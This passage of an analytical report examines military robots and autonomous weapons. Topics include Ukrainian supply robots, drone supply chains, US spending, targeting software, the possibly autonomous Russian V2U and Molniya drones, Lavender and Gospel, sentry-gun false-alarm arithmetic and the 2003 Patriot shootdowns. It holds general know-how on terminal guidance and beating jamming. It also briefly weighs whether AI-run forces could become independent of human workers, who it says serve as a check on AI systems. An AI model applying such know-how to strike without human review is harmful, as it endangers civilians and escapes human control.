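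The third case is probably too pessimistic. A robot that fails to arrive may only be stuck, and some robots that last a day at the front stop because their batteries run out, which regular deliveries would prevent. No commander would accept losing 220 robots a month for one post. The second case may be closer to a normal month, though the 20 percent and the 10 days are guesses.

The calculation also leaves out the work of unloading batteries and ammunition from the cargo robot and fitting them to the gun. The robot at the crossroads drove back to people for this. If every armed robot does the same, its post will be empty while it is away unless a second robot takes turns with it.

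Driving the cargo robots takes little labour. At an assumed average speed of 5 kilometres an hour, 19 round trips of 20 kilometres take 76 hours, about half of one person's working month. Self-driving software would save those hours, but people would still have to load, charge and repair the robots.

### Repair and replacement

Ukraine reduces the need for repair by buying robots that it can afford to lose. Samuel Bendett, a drone analyst, told Defense One that both Ukraine and Russia want machines that are "not very expensive" and easy to replace, with many commercial components. UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots* (2026), which relays the interview, gives high battlefield losses as the reason. It makes little sense to send a mechanic under fire to repair a cheap cargo robot. But a force that replaces robots instead of repairing them needs a steady supply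 of new ones, which moves the work from workshops near the front to factories.

Robots that come back still need mechanics, and the variety of models makes repairs harder. Ukraine has around 300 companies working on ground robots, and its defence ministry approved 67 new models for service in roughly the first half of 2026. A workshop that maintains several models may need different wheels, motors and controllers for each. A human mechanic can improvise when the right part is missing, but that is much harder to automate than changing the same battery on the same robot every day.

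In August, the Ukrainian state began buying ground robots to the ministry's own specifications for the first time, and it allowed no maker to supply more than half of any class (Mukhina, 2026, *For first time, Ukraine is tendering ground robots to ministry-set specifications*). Common specifications might make repair easier if they lead to parts that fit more than one model. The limit on each maker tends to make repair harder, because every class will have at least two makers, but it also makes a Russian missile strike on one factory less likely to stop the supply of a whole class.

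Unattended machines also have to be more reliable than crewed ones, because nobody is there to clear a jammed gun. The Pentagon has reduced its oversight of reliability, cutting its independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025. Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026) cites congressional auditors' finding that the office now monitors only 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route for buying weapons.

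### Ukraine's plan to automate frontline supply

On 18 April 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, wrote on Facebook that "100% of frontline logistics should be performed by robotic systems". The ministry planned to sign contracts for 25,000 ground robots by 1 July, about twice as many as in all of 2025. Its statement, carried by Ukranews' *Defense Ministry officials plan to sign contracts* (2026), mentioned 19 contracts worth 11 billion hryvnia (roughly $260 million). Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Defense Ministry to contract 25,000 ground robotic systems in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the ministry told its procurement agency to sign faster and set up a centre to coordinate the manufacturers.

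The ministry came fairly close. In July it said it had contracted more than 22,000 robots since the start of the year, most of them for carrying supplies, but it said only that "thousands" had been delivered to combat units. The one exact number in *Since beginning of year, more than 22,000 ground-based robotic systems* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET, is 2,069, which covers only robots that units ordered for themselves through a state-run online marketplace.

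The mission counts suggest that far fewer than 22,000 ground robots were at work in the autumn. Ground robots completed 31,398 supply and evacuation missions in October, which would be fewer than one and a half each if all 22,000 had arrived and still worked. Many must have been undelivered, destroyed, idle or busy with tasks that the ministry does not count.

Some units are much closer to the goal than others. In a November interview with the Ukrainian outlet Hromadske, a battalion commander in the 3rd Army Corps estimated that robots handled about 80 percent of the corps' frontline supply (EconoTimes, *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics*, 2026). This is one officer's estimate, and his corps is unusually keen on robots, but it is broadly consistent with the 70 percent that an officer of the 3rd Assault Brigade gave for his own unit.

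"Frontline logistics" presumably means only the few kilometres between a drop-off point and the trenches. Even if machines handled 100 percent of it, people would still drive the trucks and trains that bring supplies to the drop-off point. The plan would spare many soldiers a deadly trip, but it does not aim for a supply system without people.

The contracts come to roughly 3,500 robots a month. If each unmanned post needed 11 replacements a month, that would sustain a little over 300 posts, provided the robots came in the right mix of cargo and armed models. Spread along the 1,200 kilometres of front, the posts would be about 4 kilometres apart, and no robots would be left to supply the soldiers who hold the line.

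### Factories, parts and minerals

Ukrainian factories make all the robots in the ministry's contracts but not all of their parts, and few countries could make every part themselves. Russia has tried hard to make its drone industry independent, and it is the best-documented example of how difficult this is.

Russia wants to produce 130,000 large drones a year. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) examined 705 AI-related parts from Russian unmanned systems. More than half came from companies headquartered in the United States, including 69 percent of the memory and 57 percent of the processors. Chinese companies supplied less than 9 percent. Most of the parts were ordinary commercial electronics, which helps explain how Russia still gets them despite sanctions.

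These figures do not fully measure China's role, because they cover processors, memory and sensors but not motors, batteries and frames, where Chinese industry is strongest. The location of a company's headquarters also does not show where its chips are made, since many American firms have theirs made in Asia. Still, a Russian drone that selects its own targets probably uses a foreign processor to do so, and Russia could not easily replace that processor with one made at home.

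Russia also expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, across civilian and military work. It therefore expects that more unmanned aircraft will require many more people. Bondar describes how engineers and volunteers develop new designs in garages, and the state then finances and mass-produces the ones that work at the front. This method has been effective, and it depends on human ingenuity at least as much as on factories.

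China is better placed than Russia, Ukraine or the United States to mass-produce unmanned systems. Its companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, most of its lithium-ion battery cells and around nine tenths of its rare-earth magnets, which are used in compact electric motors. The Chinese government can also slow down its rivals by restricting exports, as it has done with drone parts since 2023 and with some rare earths and magnets since 2025. China's main weakness is advanced chips, because American export controls limit its access to both the chips and the machines for making them.

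It is much harder to judge how China's army would supply its unmanned forces in a war. Chinese state media have shown drones carrying supplies to high mountain border posts, and four-legged robots that can carry loads or weapons. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so these machines have no combat record comparable to that of Ukraine's. Parades and exercises can show that a robot is able to carry a load, but they can't show how many robots an army would lose under fire.

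In some places, mining is already more automated than military supply. Large iron-ore mines in Australia use self-driving trucks, which people supervise from a city hundreds of kilometres away. This works partly because the company controls the roads and nobody attacks the trucks. People still maintain the trucks, plan the blasting and repair the crushers.

A force also needs communications, which it cannot stockpile. Ukrainian forces used Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's satellite internet, to direct many of their strike drones and other unmanned systems in Operation Vivaldi, the offensive near Lyman, according to a Reuters article summarised by EconoTimes. A Ukrainian robot with charged batteries and plenty of ammunition may therefore still depend on an American company for its communications.

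### American programmes

The United States plans to spend far more on unmanned forces than Ukraine could, but most of that money is still only a request. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which succeeded Replicator, the Biden administration's programme to build drones in large numbers, started with about $225 million. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon wants to spend nearly $55 billion on DAWG, about 240 times as much, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

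Congress had approved none of this by early December 2026. The administration put $53.6 billion for drone production into a separate $350 billion package that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The package also contains $113.1 billion for the defence industry, including money for critical minerals and more resilient supply chains. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reported that the package appears to have reached a dead end.

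The ordinary spending bills would provide much less. The House Appropriations Committee approved $1 billion for the group in the summer, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. In November, Republicans on the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed an additional $3 billion in the committee's *Defense, 2027*. Even if the two amounts were combined, the group would get about 7 percent of what the Pentagon wants.

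Neither bill is law. A stopgap measure funds the government at roughly the previous year's level until 11 December, and Democrats take control of Congress in January (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). The $54 billion figure is not a reliable measure of the size of the American programme.

The Pentagon nevertheless delivered more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned boats and underwater vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East in 2026, at a total cost of $782 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026). Most of these items are for shooting down or disabling enemy drones. The Pentagon also plans to set up a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, if Congress approves.

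Ground robots are a small part of American spending. The Pentagon committed just over $115 million to them in fiscal 2026, less than half the value of the 19 Ukrainian contracts. Some of the money is for supply. The Marines and an Army Ranger regiment are spending nearly $25 million on more than a dozen robots from the company Overland AI to carry supplies and counter drones. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Companies For New Autonomous Logistics, Breaching Prototyping Efforts* reported that the Army has also chosen five companies to work on supply robots under Project Sustainment. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Makes Final FY 2026 APFIT Awards, Surpasses $2B in Awards* lists $32.58 million for the Marines' Autonomous Low-Profile Vehicle, apparently a version of the low-lying cargo boat they have been testing.

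The Overland robots cost up to about $2 million each, though the price may include equipment and support. If the 19 Ukrainian contracts covered all 25,000 robots, a Ukrainian robot cost about $10,000. The contracts may have covered fewer, which would make each robot more expensive, but the American robots probably still cost dozens of times as much. The American robots are supposed to drive themselves when they lose contact with their operators, which most Ukrainian robots cannot do. Whether this is worth the extra money depends mostly on how many robots are lost. A single post that needed 11 replacements a month would cost over $250 million a year at $2 million per robot.

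### Guarding energy sites, ports and sea areas

Guarding a power station or a port in peacetime is easier than guarding a trench. These sites have electricity, paved roads and mechanics, and most intruders are not soldiers. In 2010 the American agency responsible for nuclear weapons began using an unarmed robot vehicle to patrol part of its Nevada test site. It followed set routes and alerted human guards when it detected someone. It did not have to survive an attack or stop anyone by itself.

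At sea, Singapore's navy has sent unmanned boats on patrol in the busy Singapore Strait since early 2025, with operators ashore. The US Navy uses small unmanned sailing vessels to watch the waters around the Arabian Peninsula. In August 2022 an Iranian ship took one of them in tow in the Persian Gulf. The vessel could report what was happening around it, but the Iranian ship let it go only after a crewed American patrol ship and a helicopter arrived.

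The US Marine Corps recently turned an artillery unit into its first battalion for unmanned trucks that each carry two anti-ship missiles, with a range of more than 100 nautical miles. These trucks could keep enemy warships out of a strait, but marines still have to move, reload and protect them.

Using a resource takes more people than guarding it. An army that surrounded an oil field with armed robots would still need engineers to run the pumps and crews to repair the pipeline. If these workers refused to come, the army could keep the oil from its enemy but not sell it.

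### How close machines are to self-sufficiency

A force would be self-sufficient if it could replace its own losses without human labour. It would have to make and deliver the robots, and also make their chips, batteries and ammunition and the machines in the factories. No armed force is close to doing this. In the Ukrainian units that use robots most, people still load, charge, repair and build them, and usually drive them too.

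Automated factories would remove part of this labour. The Japanese company Fanuc has for decades run factories where robots make parts for other robots, unattended for long periods. But people design the products, maintain the equipment and bring in parts from hundreds of suppliers. Automation also works best when a factory makes the same product for a long time, but Ukrainian manufacturers keep changing their robots as Russian forces adapt. An automated factory that couldn't keep up with these changes could produce robots cheaply, but they would be of little use at the front.

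General-purpose robots could make a bigger difference, because most of the remaining jobs are done by hand in places built for people. A machine that could change a battery, load a gun, replace a wheel and tighten a bolt on an assembly line would do work that still needs people at nearly every stage. It might also help build more machines like itself. Progress towards self-sufficiency could then be quite sudden, since one improvement in dexterity would automate many jobs at once.

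Fedorov, who has since left the defence ministry, wants to get a humanoid robot into combat within six months and to take a Russian position without infantry within a year. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reported these goals in September 2026. A humanoid that could reliably change batteries in the mud for a month would matter more for holding ground than one that carried a rifle for a day.

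Even very capable robots would not soon make a force self-sufficient. A modern chip factory takes years to build and relies on specialised machines and chemicals that only a few companies can make. Replacing all the people in this supply chain seems unlikely within a few years and could well take decades. Until then, a force without soldiers would still depend on workers, and some people see this dependence as a check on rulers and on AI systems.

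A stockpile could make up for much of this. At 11 replacement robots per post each month, 22,000 robots would keep 100 posts going for about 20 months, even if every factory stopped on the first day. Whoever controlled the stockpile would also need enough ammunition, electricity and spare parts for those months, and somebody or something to charge, load and send out the robots. Automating a few depots is a far smaller task than automating mines and chip factories, so a force that was still far from self-sufficient could last long enough to win a war.

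## How machines find and choose targets

A stockpile can keep an unmanned post supplied for months, but its machines must also find the enemy and avoid attacking anyone else. This takes six steps: detecting an object, classifying it, tracking it, deciding whether to attack, striking, and assessing the result. Software now helps with all six, and in a few Russian drones it may do everything from detection to the strike.

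### From detection to assessment

Detection means noticing that something in the picture might matter. A drone's camera produces 30 or more frames a second, and software trained on labelled pictures scans these frames for similar shapes. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report on how Ukraine uses such software. She found that drones could recognise targets from about one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from two kilometres in ideal conditions.

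Good pilots still often see more than the software. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that models trained on footage of Russian tanks still miss many targets that people spot. The camera is part of the problem, because a distant tank may cover only a few pixels. Few armies want to put an expensive thermal camera on a drone that will explode on its first flight.

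Targeting software classifies objects by giving each one a label, usually with a confidence score. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit the size of a bar of soap, sorts what its camera sees into infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery, tanks and a few other types. Merlin Hipp, the founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty. That score is the software's own estimate, so it doesn't necessarily mean that eight in ten labels are right. Nor does the label "minivan" show whether soldiers or a family are inside, which matters more than the type of vehicle.

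Tracking means following an object as it moves. With a $50 to $100 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, a pilot finds a truck on the video feed and flips a switch. One algorithm then follows the truck from frame to frame while another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline. Some trackers do not classify the object at all. As Bondar described it in April 2026, the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood, could follow any moving object that its operator had marked and that stood out from its background, but its software could not distinguish a tank from a tractor.

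A person watching the video feed normally decides whether to attack, and may also consult a map or a commander. Ukraine's defence ministry says a person still makes this decision for every drone with AI guidance. But that person can lose control of the drone well before it hits. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres and 36 seconds to cover a kilometre. During that time, the pilot can adjust its path if the radio link still works, but without the link nobody can call off the attack, even if a bus pulls up beside the target.

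Assessing the result of a strike is probably the least automated step. A drone that explodes destroys its own camera, so another drone has to watch. Ukrainian operators view the footage together and log what was destroyed, with some help from software. A drone that has lost its link cannot report what it hit. If no people were at a position, the gun guarding it would have to assess its own fire, because otherwise it could keep shooting at a dead man or stop before the attack ended.

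### Jamming and the control link

A pilot needs one radio signal to carry commands to the drone and another to carry video back. A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can no longer pick out the signal. Jammers do the same to GPS. Russian units place portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and use bigger ones to cover much larger areas. Ukrainian jammers frequently disrupt Ukrainian drones too. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, often just as the drone descends towards its target and the pilot needs the picture most.

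A pilot can lock the software on to a tank from a kilometre away, outside the range of a small jammer, and the drone can then fly through the jamming without further commands. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems, also has a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves a jammed area. The pilot can then take over again and look for a target.

This works only if the pilot can see the target before losing the link. A defender with stronger jammers can cut the link earlier, and the attacker's next option is software that looks for a target by itself. One expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to guide a weapon to an area, where it would search for and identify targets on its own. He thinks operators will still be needed for years, because an error during a 200-kilometre flight could cause the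 drone to attack friendly troops or civilians.

There are other ways to keep a person in control despite jamming, so it doesn't make onboard autonomy inevitable. Many drones now trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries video and commands and can't be jammed. According to Fakti.bg's *With cheap optical drones! Russian army successfully bypasses Ukrainian power grid defenses*, Russian pilots have used such drones to hit electrical substations 16 to 26 kilometres behind the front. But the cable adds weight and can snap. Russia also connects its long-range drones in mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others. In *'Very difficult to defeat'*, Moroziuk (2026) describes their use in precise strikes on Kyiv. Onboard autonomy's big advantage over both methods is that it needs only a small computer and a camera.

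### How much terminal guidance helps

Soldiers and manufacturers told CSIS that terminal guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of about 6.7 drones per hit without the guidance and 1.3 with it. Assuming a drone costs $500 and the guidance module another $100, the cost of a hit falls from about $3,300 to $800. Crews also launch far fewer drones per hit, which matters at least as much to an army short of people.

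These figures probably overstate the benefit for a good crew. Highly skilled pilots already hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without guidance, so it roughly doubles their hit rate. The main gain is that an average pilot, after less than a day of training in the new functions, can now do better than a very good one used to. The figures also count a drone as a hit if it lands within a reasonable distance of the target, and a drone that strikes a tank's thickest armour may not destroy it.

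The figures are also old by the standards of this war, and they came from interviews rather than a trial. Some of those interviews were with companies that sell guidance. Newer figures are hard to find. More than a year later, The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* still used the CSIS numbers.

The best newer evidence comes from a test of seven companies' drones that Ukraine's defence ministry held in September 2026 with Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster. Each drone flew two kilometres, locked on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and tried to hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the vehicle at least twice in three tries, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*.

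A drone that hits 75 percent of the time would have an 84 percent chance of passing this test, so about six of seven companies would be expected to pass. With a hit rate of 15 percent, each company's chance would be only 6 percent. The result therefore fits the older claim quite well, although there were too few tries to tell 75 percent from 60 or 90. The test also took place on a range, and the announcement doesn't mention jamming, nets or defenders shooting back.

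The ministry says that successful strikes with AI guidance increased tenfold between January and September, but it does not say how many there were. They started from a low base. In 2024, when Ukraine was building about two million drones a year, it began buying 10,000 with AI guidance.

### Russian drones that may choose their own targets

The V2U, a small Russian attack drone with wings, goes further than terminal guidance if Ukrainian reports are right. Russia first used it in combat in February 2025 and by May was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who inspects the wreckage. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that investigators found a warhead of nearly three kilograms, a good camera, a laser sensor pointing at the ground, a drive that could store pictures of the terrain,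 and a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that can run image-recognition software.

Ukraine's military intelligence concluded that the V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself. But the drones also carried a mobile internet modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which let an operator fly them manually. The parts alone could not show whether a person or the software had chosen the target of a particular strike.

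Later wrecks are better evidence of autonomy. Bondar reports that V2Us recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no communication system. Nobody could have steered these later drones after launch. They might still have flown to a target the crew had picked beforehand, as many cruise missiles do. However, they reportedly ran YOLOv5, a free program that finds and labels objects in pictures, which would be much less useful to a drone that only needed to reach fixed coordinates. Bondar calls the V2U "likely" fully autonomous, which seems about right.

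The V2U's best-known attack is weaker evidence that the drone chooses its own targets. In May 2025 seven V2Us struck the village of Velykyi Burluk in Kharkiv region. In Beskrestnov's account, they detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and then dived. They may have used colours painted on their wings to identify one another. Bondar cites this as a case of drones choosing a target as a group, but wrecks from a month or two later still contained modems, so operators could have been directing the attack. If the software did choose, it may have misidentified civilians as soldiers. As Long War Journal points out, its programmers may also have set it to attack civilian vehicles, because troops on both sides use them.

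Most of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has the wrecks and also has good reason to publicize them. TechRadar found no independent confirmation of Ukrainian intelligence's description of the V2U.

A Molniya drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 may be a clearer case. The New York Times reported on the investigation in August, and several other outlets summarised its report. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says that operators had sent the drone towards an area. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) adds that it hit a wall while trying to reach a petrol station, and that Ukrainian investigators believe the software picked the final target. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) reports that the drone's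 Jetson Orin computer was unencrypted, so the investigators could read the code that specified what to look for. This code is better evidence than a missing modem, but these investigators are also from one side of the war.

If they are right, the Molniya has changed from a drone that follows whatever its operator marks into one that can find something to attack. This matters more than the V2U because Russia uses so many Molniyas, reportedly launching about 2,200 of one model in September 2025 alone. Nvidia doesn't sell the computer in Russia, but Russian buyers can get it through resale markets, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, said in December 2026 that Russia's automatic target recognition software still makes a significant number of errors, according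 to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

In June 2026, CSIS called some Russian systems "fully autonomous" but said nobody had fielded end-to-end autonomy. A machine with end-to-end autonomy would receive only a goal, then plan its own route, find and identify a target and choose how to strike. No known drone does all of that. Judging by drones like the V2U, "fully autonomous" probably means only that nobody controls the drone after launch. People still choose the V2U's search area, load its maps and decide to launch it.

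Under the American definition, a drone that picks one of several vehicles in its search area and attacks it without an operator's involvement is an autonomous weapon system. By that definition, Russia has probably used autonomous weapon systems in combat, though it is unclear how often.

The developers and analysts Euromaidan Press interviewed were more sceptical. Most said that weapons which do the whole job by themselves did not exist yet, although one drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard said both sides already had the capability and rarely used it. That capability also covers only one short flight, in which the drone chooses a target once before it is destroyed.

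### When the choice happens in command software

Software can choose a drone's target even if the drone itself can't recognise targets. For example, a program could detect a truck in a satellite image, link it to an intercepted radio message, rank it above other targets and send its coordinates to the nearest drone, which then flies there. If nobody reviews the program's choice, the strike kills the truck's crew without any person having selected them.

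No army is known to work entirely like this, but parts of the process exist. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. It now combines drone video, satellite images, sound sensors and reports from civilians, and tracks friendly drones so that they don't get in each other's way. Its AI tools rank live video by how much is happening, so that analysts can ignore drones flying over empty fields. Analysts still do most of the identifying and logging. But the ranking already affects whom the army attacks, because analysts are unlikely to pick targets from feeds they aren't watching.

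Delta's developers found that several small models, each trained for a particular type of footage, were more accurate than one large model. They test the models on pictures of tanks hidden in bushes or covered by nets. Russia is building an equivalent of Delta, called Svod, and its drone units already use another program, Glaz/Groza. The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a permanent programme in March 2026. CSIS considers Maven good at intelligence and targeting but says it was not built to coordinate thousands of drones in real time.

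Bondar and Mande propose counting command software as a weapon. They would keep the American test of whether a system selects and engages targets, but apply it to any agent, whether it is inside a munition or commands one. This seems right in the truck example, where the drone simply flies to coordinates and a separate program chooses the target. A rule that applied only to the drone would not cover that program. The American definition arguably covers it already, because it refers to what a system does and not to what it is made of. Bondar and Mande agree, but say that people still read the definition as being about drones and missiles.

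The proposal is meant to make the directive cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. Taken literally, that includes software that transcribes intercepted phone calls, and a rule that broad would be hard to apply. The proposal's definition is narrower and covers only agents that both select and engage targets, so it leaves out programs that recommend targets for a person to approve, which is what most targeting software does today.

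Israel has used such programs in Gaza. The army has said publicly that a system called the Gospel helps it produce targets quickly. The Gospel reportedly recommends buildings and other structures. In April 2024 the magazines +972 and Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, described a second system, Lavender, which rated how likely individual residents were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that a sample check had found about 90 percent of the names correct, and that some of the six then approved names with hardly any review.

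The army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. In both accounts, a person approves each strike, so neither describes an autonomous weapon system. They differ over how much of a check that approval was, and outsiders cannot settle this without the army's records. If the officers are right about the sample, and it was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were listed by mistake.

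### A sentry that watches a village

An error rate that sounds low can be disastrous when a machine monitors ordinary people for a long time. Suppose a sentry gun guards a road into a village for a month, and 9,000 people pass it, 10 of them enemy fighters. Its software correctly raises an alarm for 95 percent of the fighters and wrongly raises one for 1 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and they favor the software, because a fighter in ordinary clothes with a rifle under his coat looks much like anyone else.

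On average, the software would detect 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 fighters and raise 0.01 × 8,990 = 89.9 false alarms, so about 90 of the 99 alarms would be wrong. If the gun fired at every alarm, it would shoot around 90 people who were not fighters and nine or ten who were.

The software's error rates are the same everywhere, but the share of alarms that are wrong depends on who walks past:

| Place | People seen | Fighters among them | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are wrong |
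|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village road | 9,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 89.9 | 90% |
| Nearly deserted town | 200 | 50 | 47.5 | 1.5 | 3% |
| No man's land | 100 | 95 | 90.3 | 0.05 | less than 0.1% |

The same gun could therefore work well in a trench and then kill many civilians after the army moved it to a village. Tests at the front would not reveal this danger, because hardly any civilians are there for it to mistake for soldiers.

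Better software would help, but for even half of the alarms in the village to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. For 19 in 20 to be right, it would have to fall to about one in 18,000. A second, equally accurate check would cut the 90 false alarms to about one, but only if the two checks made unrelated mistakes. If a farmer is carrying a long-handled tool, two programs will probably both classify it as a rifle.

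More realistically, the 9,000 people may be 300 residents who each pass once a day. If every pass carries an independent 1 percent risk of a false alarm, about a quarter of the residents would set one off within the month. Once the gun had killed a few of them, the others would stop using the road. The army would then be keeping everyone out of the area, and would hardly be holding the village in any useful sense.

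False alarms are much less worrying if the sentry calls a person instead of firing. An operator would get about three alarms a day and could check each one carefully instead of watching 300 people go by, though weeks of false alarms might make the operator less careful. Ukraine already uses one detection system this way. Zvook, a network of microphones, listens for drones and missiles, and has a false positive rate of 1.6 percent, according to CSIS. The army uses its alarms to decide when to switch on a radar, so a false alarm does little harm.

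### Surrender, wounds and deception

A sentry that always recognised enemy soldiers would still have to detect when it must not shoot them. The laws of war protect soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Software that labels objects isn't designed to make this distinction, because the same man in the same uniform can go from lawful target to protected person within moments.

Soldiers may surrender by raising their hands, waving a shirt or dropping their rifles, and the Russians in the bunker near Kharkiv wrote a message on cardboard. A programmer could train software on the most common gestures, but there is much less footage of surrenders than of tanks. People also surrender in smoke and at night, when a thermal camera may show only a warm shape walking towards the gun.

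Recognizing a wounded soldier is harder still. A soldier lying still may be dead, unconscious, hiding or taking aim, and one crawling may be trying to reach a medic or a machine gun. Human soldiers make mistakes about this too, but they can wait, shout or move for a better view. A sentry gun faces the problem every time it hits someone, because it then has to decide whether to fire again.

Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys. Developers say their software can sometimes identify decoys that fool people. It can also be fooled by disguises that a person would see through. After Ukrainian drones raided its air bases in 2025, Russia put tyres and new coats of paint on its bombers, apparently so that they would no longer match the images stored in the drones, though a pilot would still have recognised them.

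Developers deal with this by constantly retraining their software. The makers of Zvook need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, and then they update every station remotely. A sentry that had lost its radio link could not get these updates, so an enemy who found a trick that worked could keep using it for the rest of the month.

An enemy can use any rule that protects people to get past the gun. If the gun never fires at someone whose hands are up, attackers can walk towards it with their hands up. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a war crime, but that won't stop everyone. A human guard could make a person who is surrendering lie down and then search them, which a gun cannot do.

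## What human control requires and how it is lost

The usual proposal for preventing mistakes like these is to keep a person in control of the weapon, but putting someone at the screen is not enough. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries operated by trained American crews shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq. One battery fired because an officer gave an order without realising it would trigger a launch.

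### Five conditions

For a person to control a weapon, at least five things must be true, and an inspector could check each one. The person has to know what the weapon will do once it is on, including if it loses contact. The inspector could ask operators to predict what it would do in different situations, then test their predictions. The person also needs enough information and time to judge an attack, so the inspector could time decisions and count how often operators overrule the software. The weapon must stay within limits of place and time that a person has set. Someone must be able to stop it, and a drill would show how long that takes. Finally, a particular person must answer for the result, which requires a record of who gave which order and what they knew.

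A weapon can fail to meet one condition for human control and still be under reasonable control. Gunners can't call back an artillery shell, but they know roughly where it will land, and it usually lands within a minute or two. When a weapon picks its own targets for weeks, missing a condition is much riskier, because far more can change before anyone stops it.

### "Meaningful" control and "appropriate" judgment

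Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate in 2013. Many governments have since adopted it, but it has no agreed definition. Its supporters generally want a person to know enough about each attack, or about a small group of attacks in one place and period, to judge whether it is lawful.

The US Department of Defense requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In American officials' view, the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a commander can exercise this judgment when deciding where, when and how to use the weapon, without approving each shot.

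The two phrases would probably lead to different answers for a sentry gun that a commander leaves on for a month to guard a road. The American phrase could permit it if the commander understood the gun and had good reason to expect only enemy soldiers on that road. Most versions of meaningful human control would rule it out because nobody would know whom the gun was about to shoot. Both would allow a warship's gun to shoot down missiles while the crew watches. Neither clearly settles whether an analyst may approve 40 targets an hour on a program's advice. The analyst approves every attack, which is more than the American phrase requires, but that approval means little if the analyst can't check the advice.

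Vague wording about human control has already failed once. American air defence weapons had to be under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined that requirement, writes John Hawley in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years. He writes that developers and users considered the requirement met even when it meant little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station".

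### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where misidentifying a target was much less of a worry.

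When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War they used it anyway against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrived too fast for people to manage every step. Hawley thinks the Army was too pleased with the results. It kept using automatic mode but trained its crews less and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but the Army did not act on it.

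In late March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. Commanders then had the crews keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had checked the target again.

This safeguard failed in early April. Radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers brought to ready. He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, and its seeker locked on to a US Navy F/A-18. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) names the dead as Kevin Main and David Williams, the crew of the Tornado, and Nathan White, who was flying the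 F/A-18.

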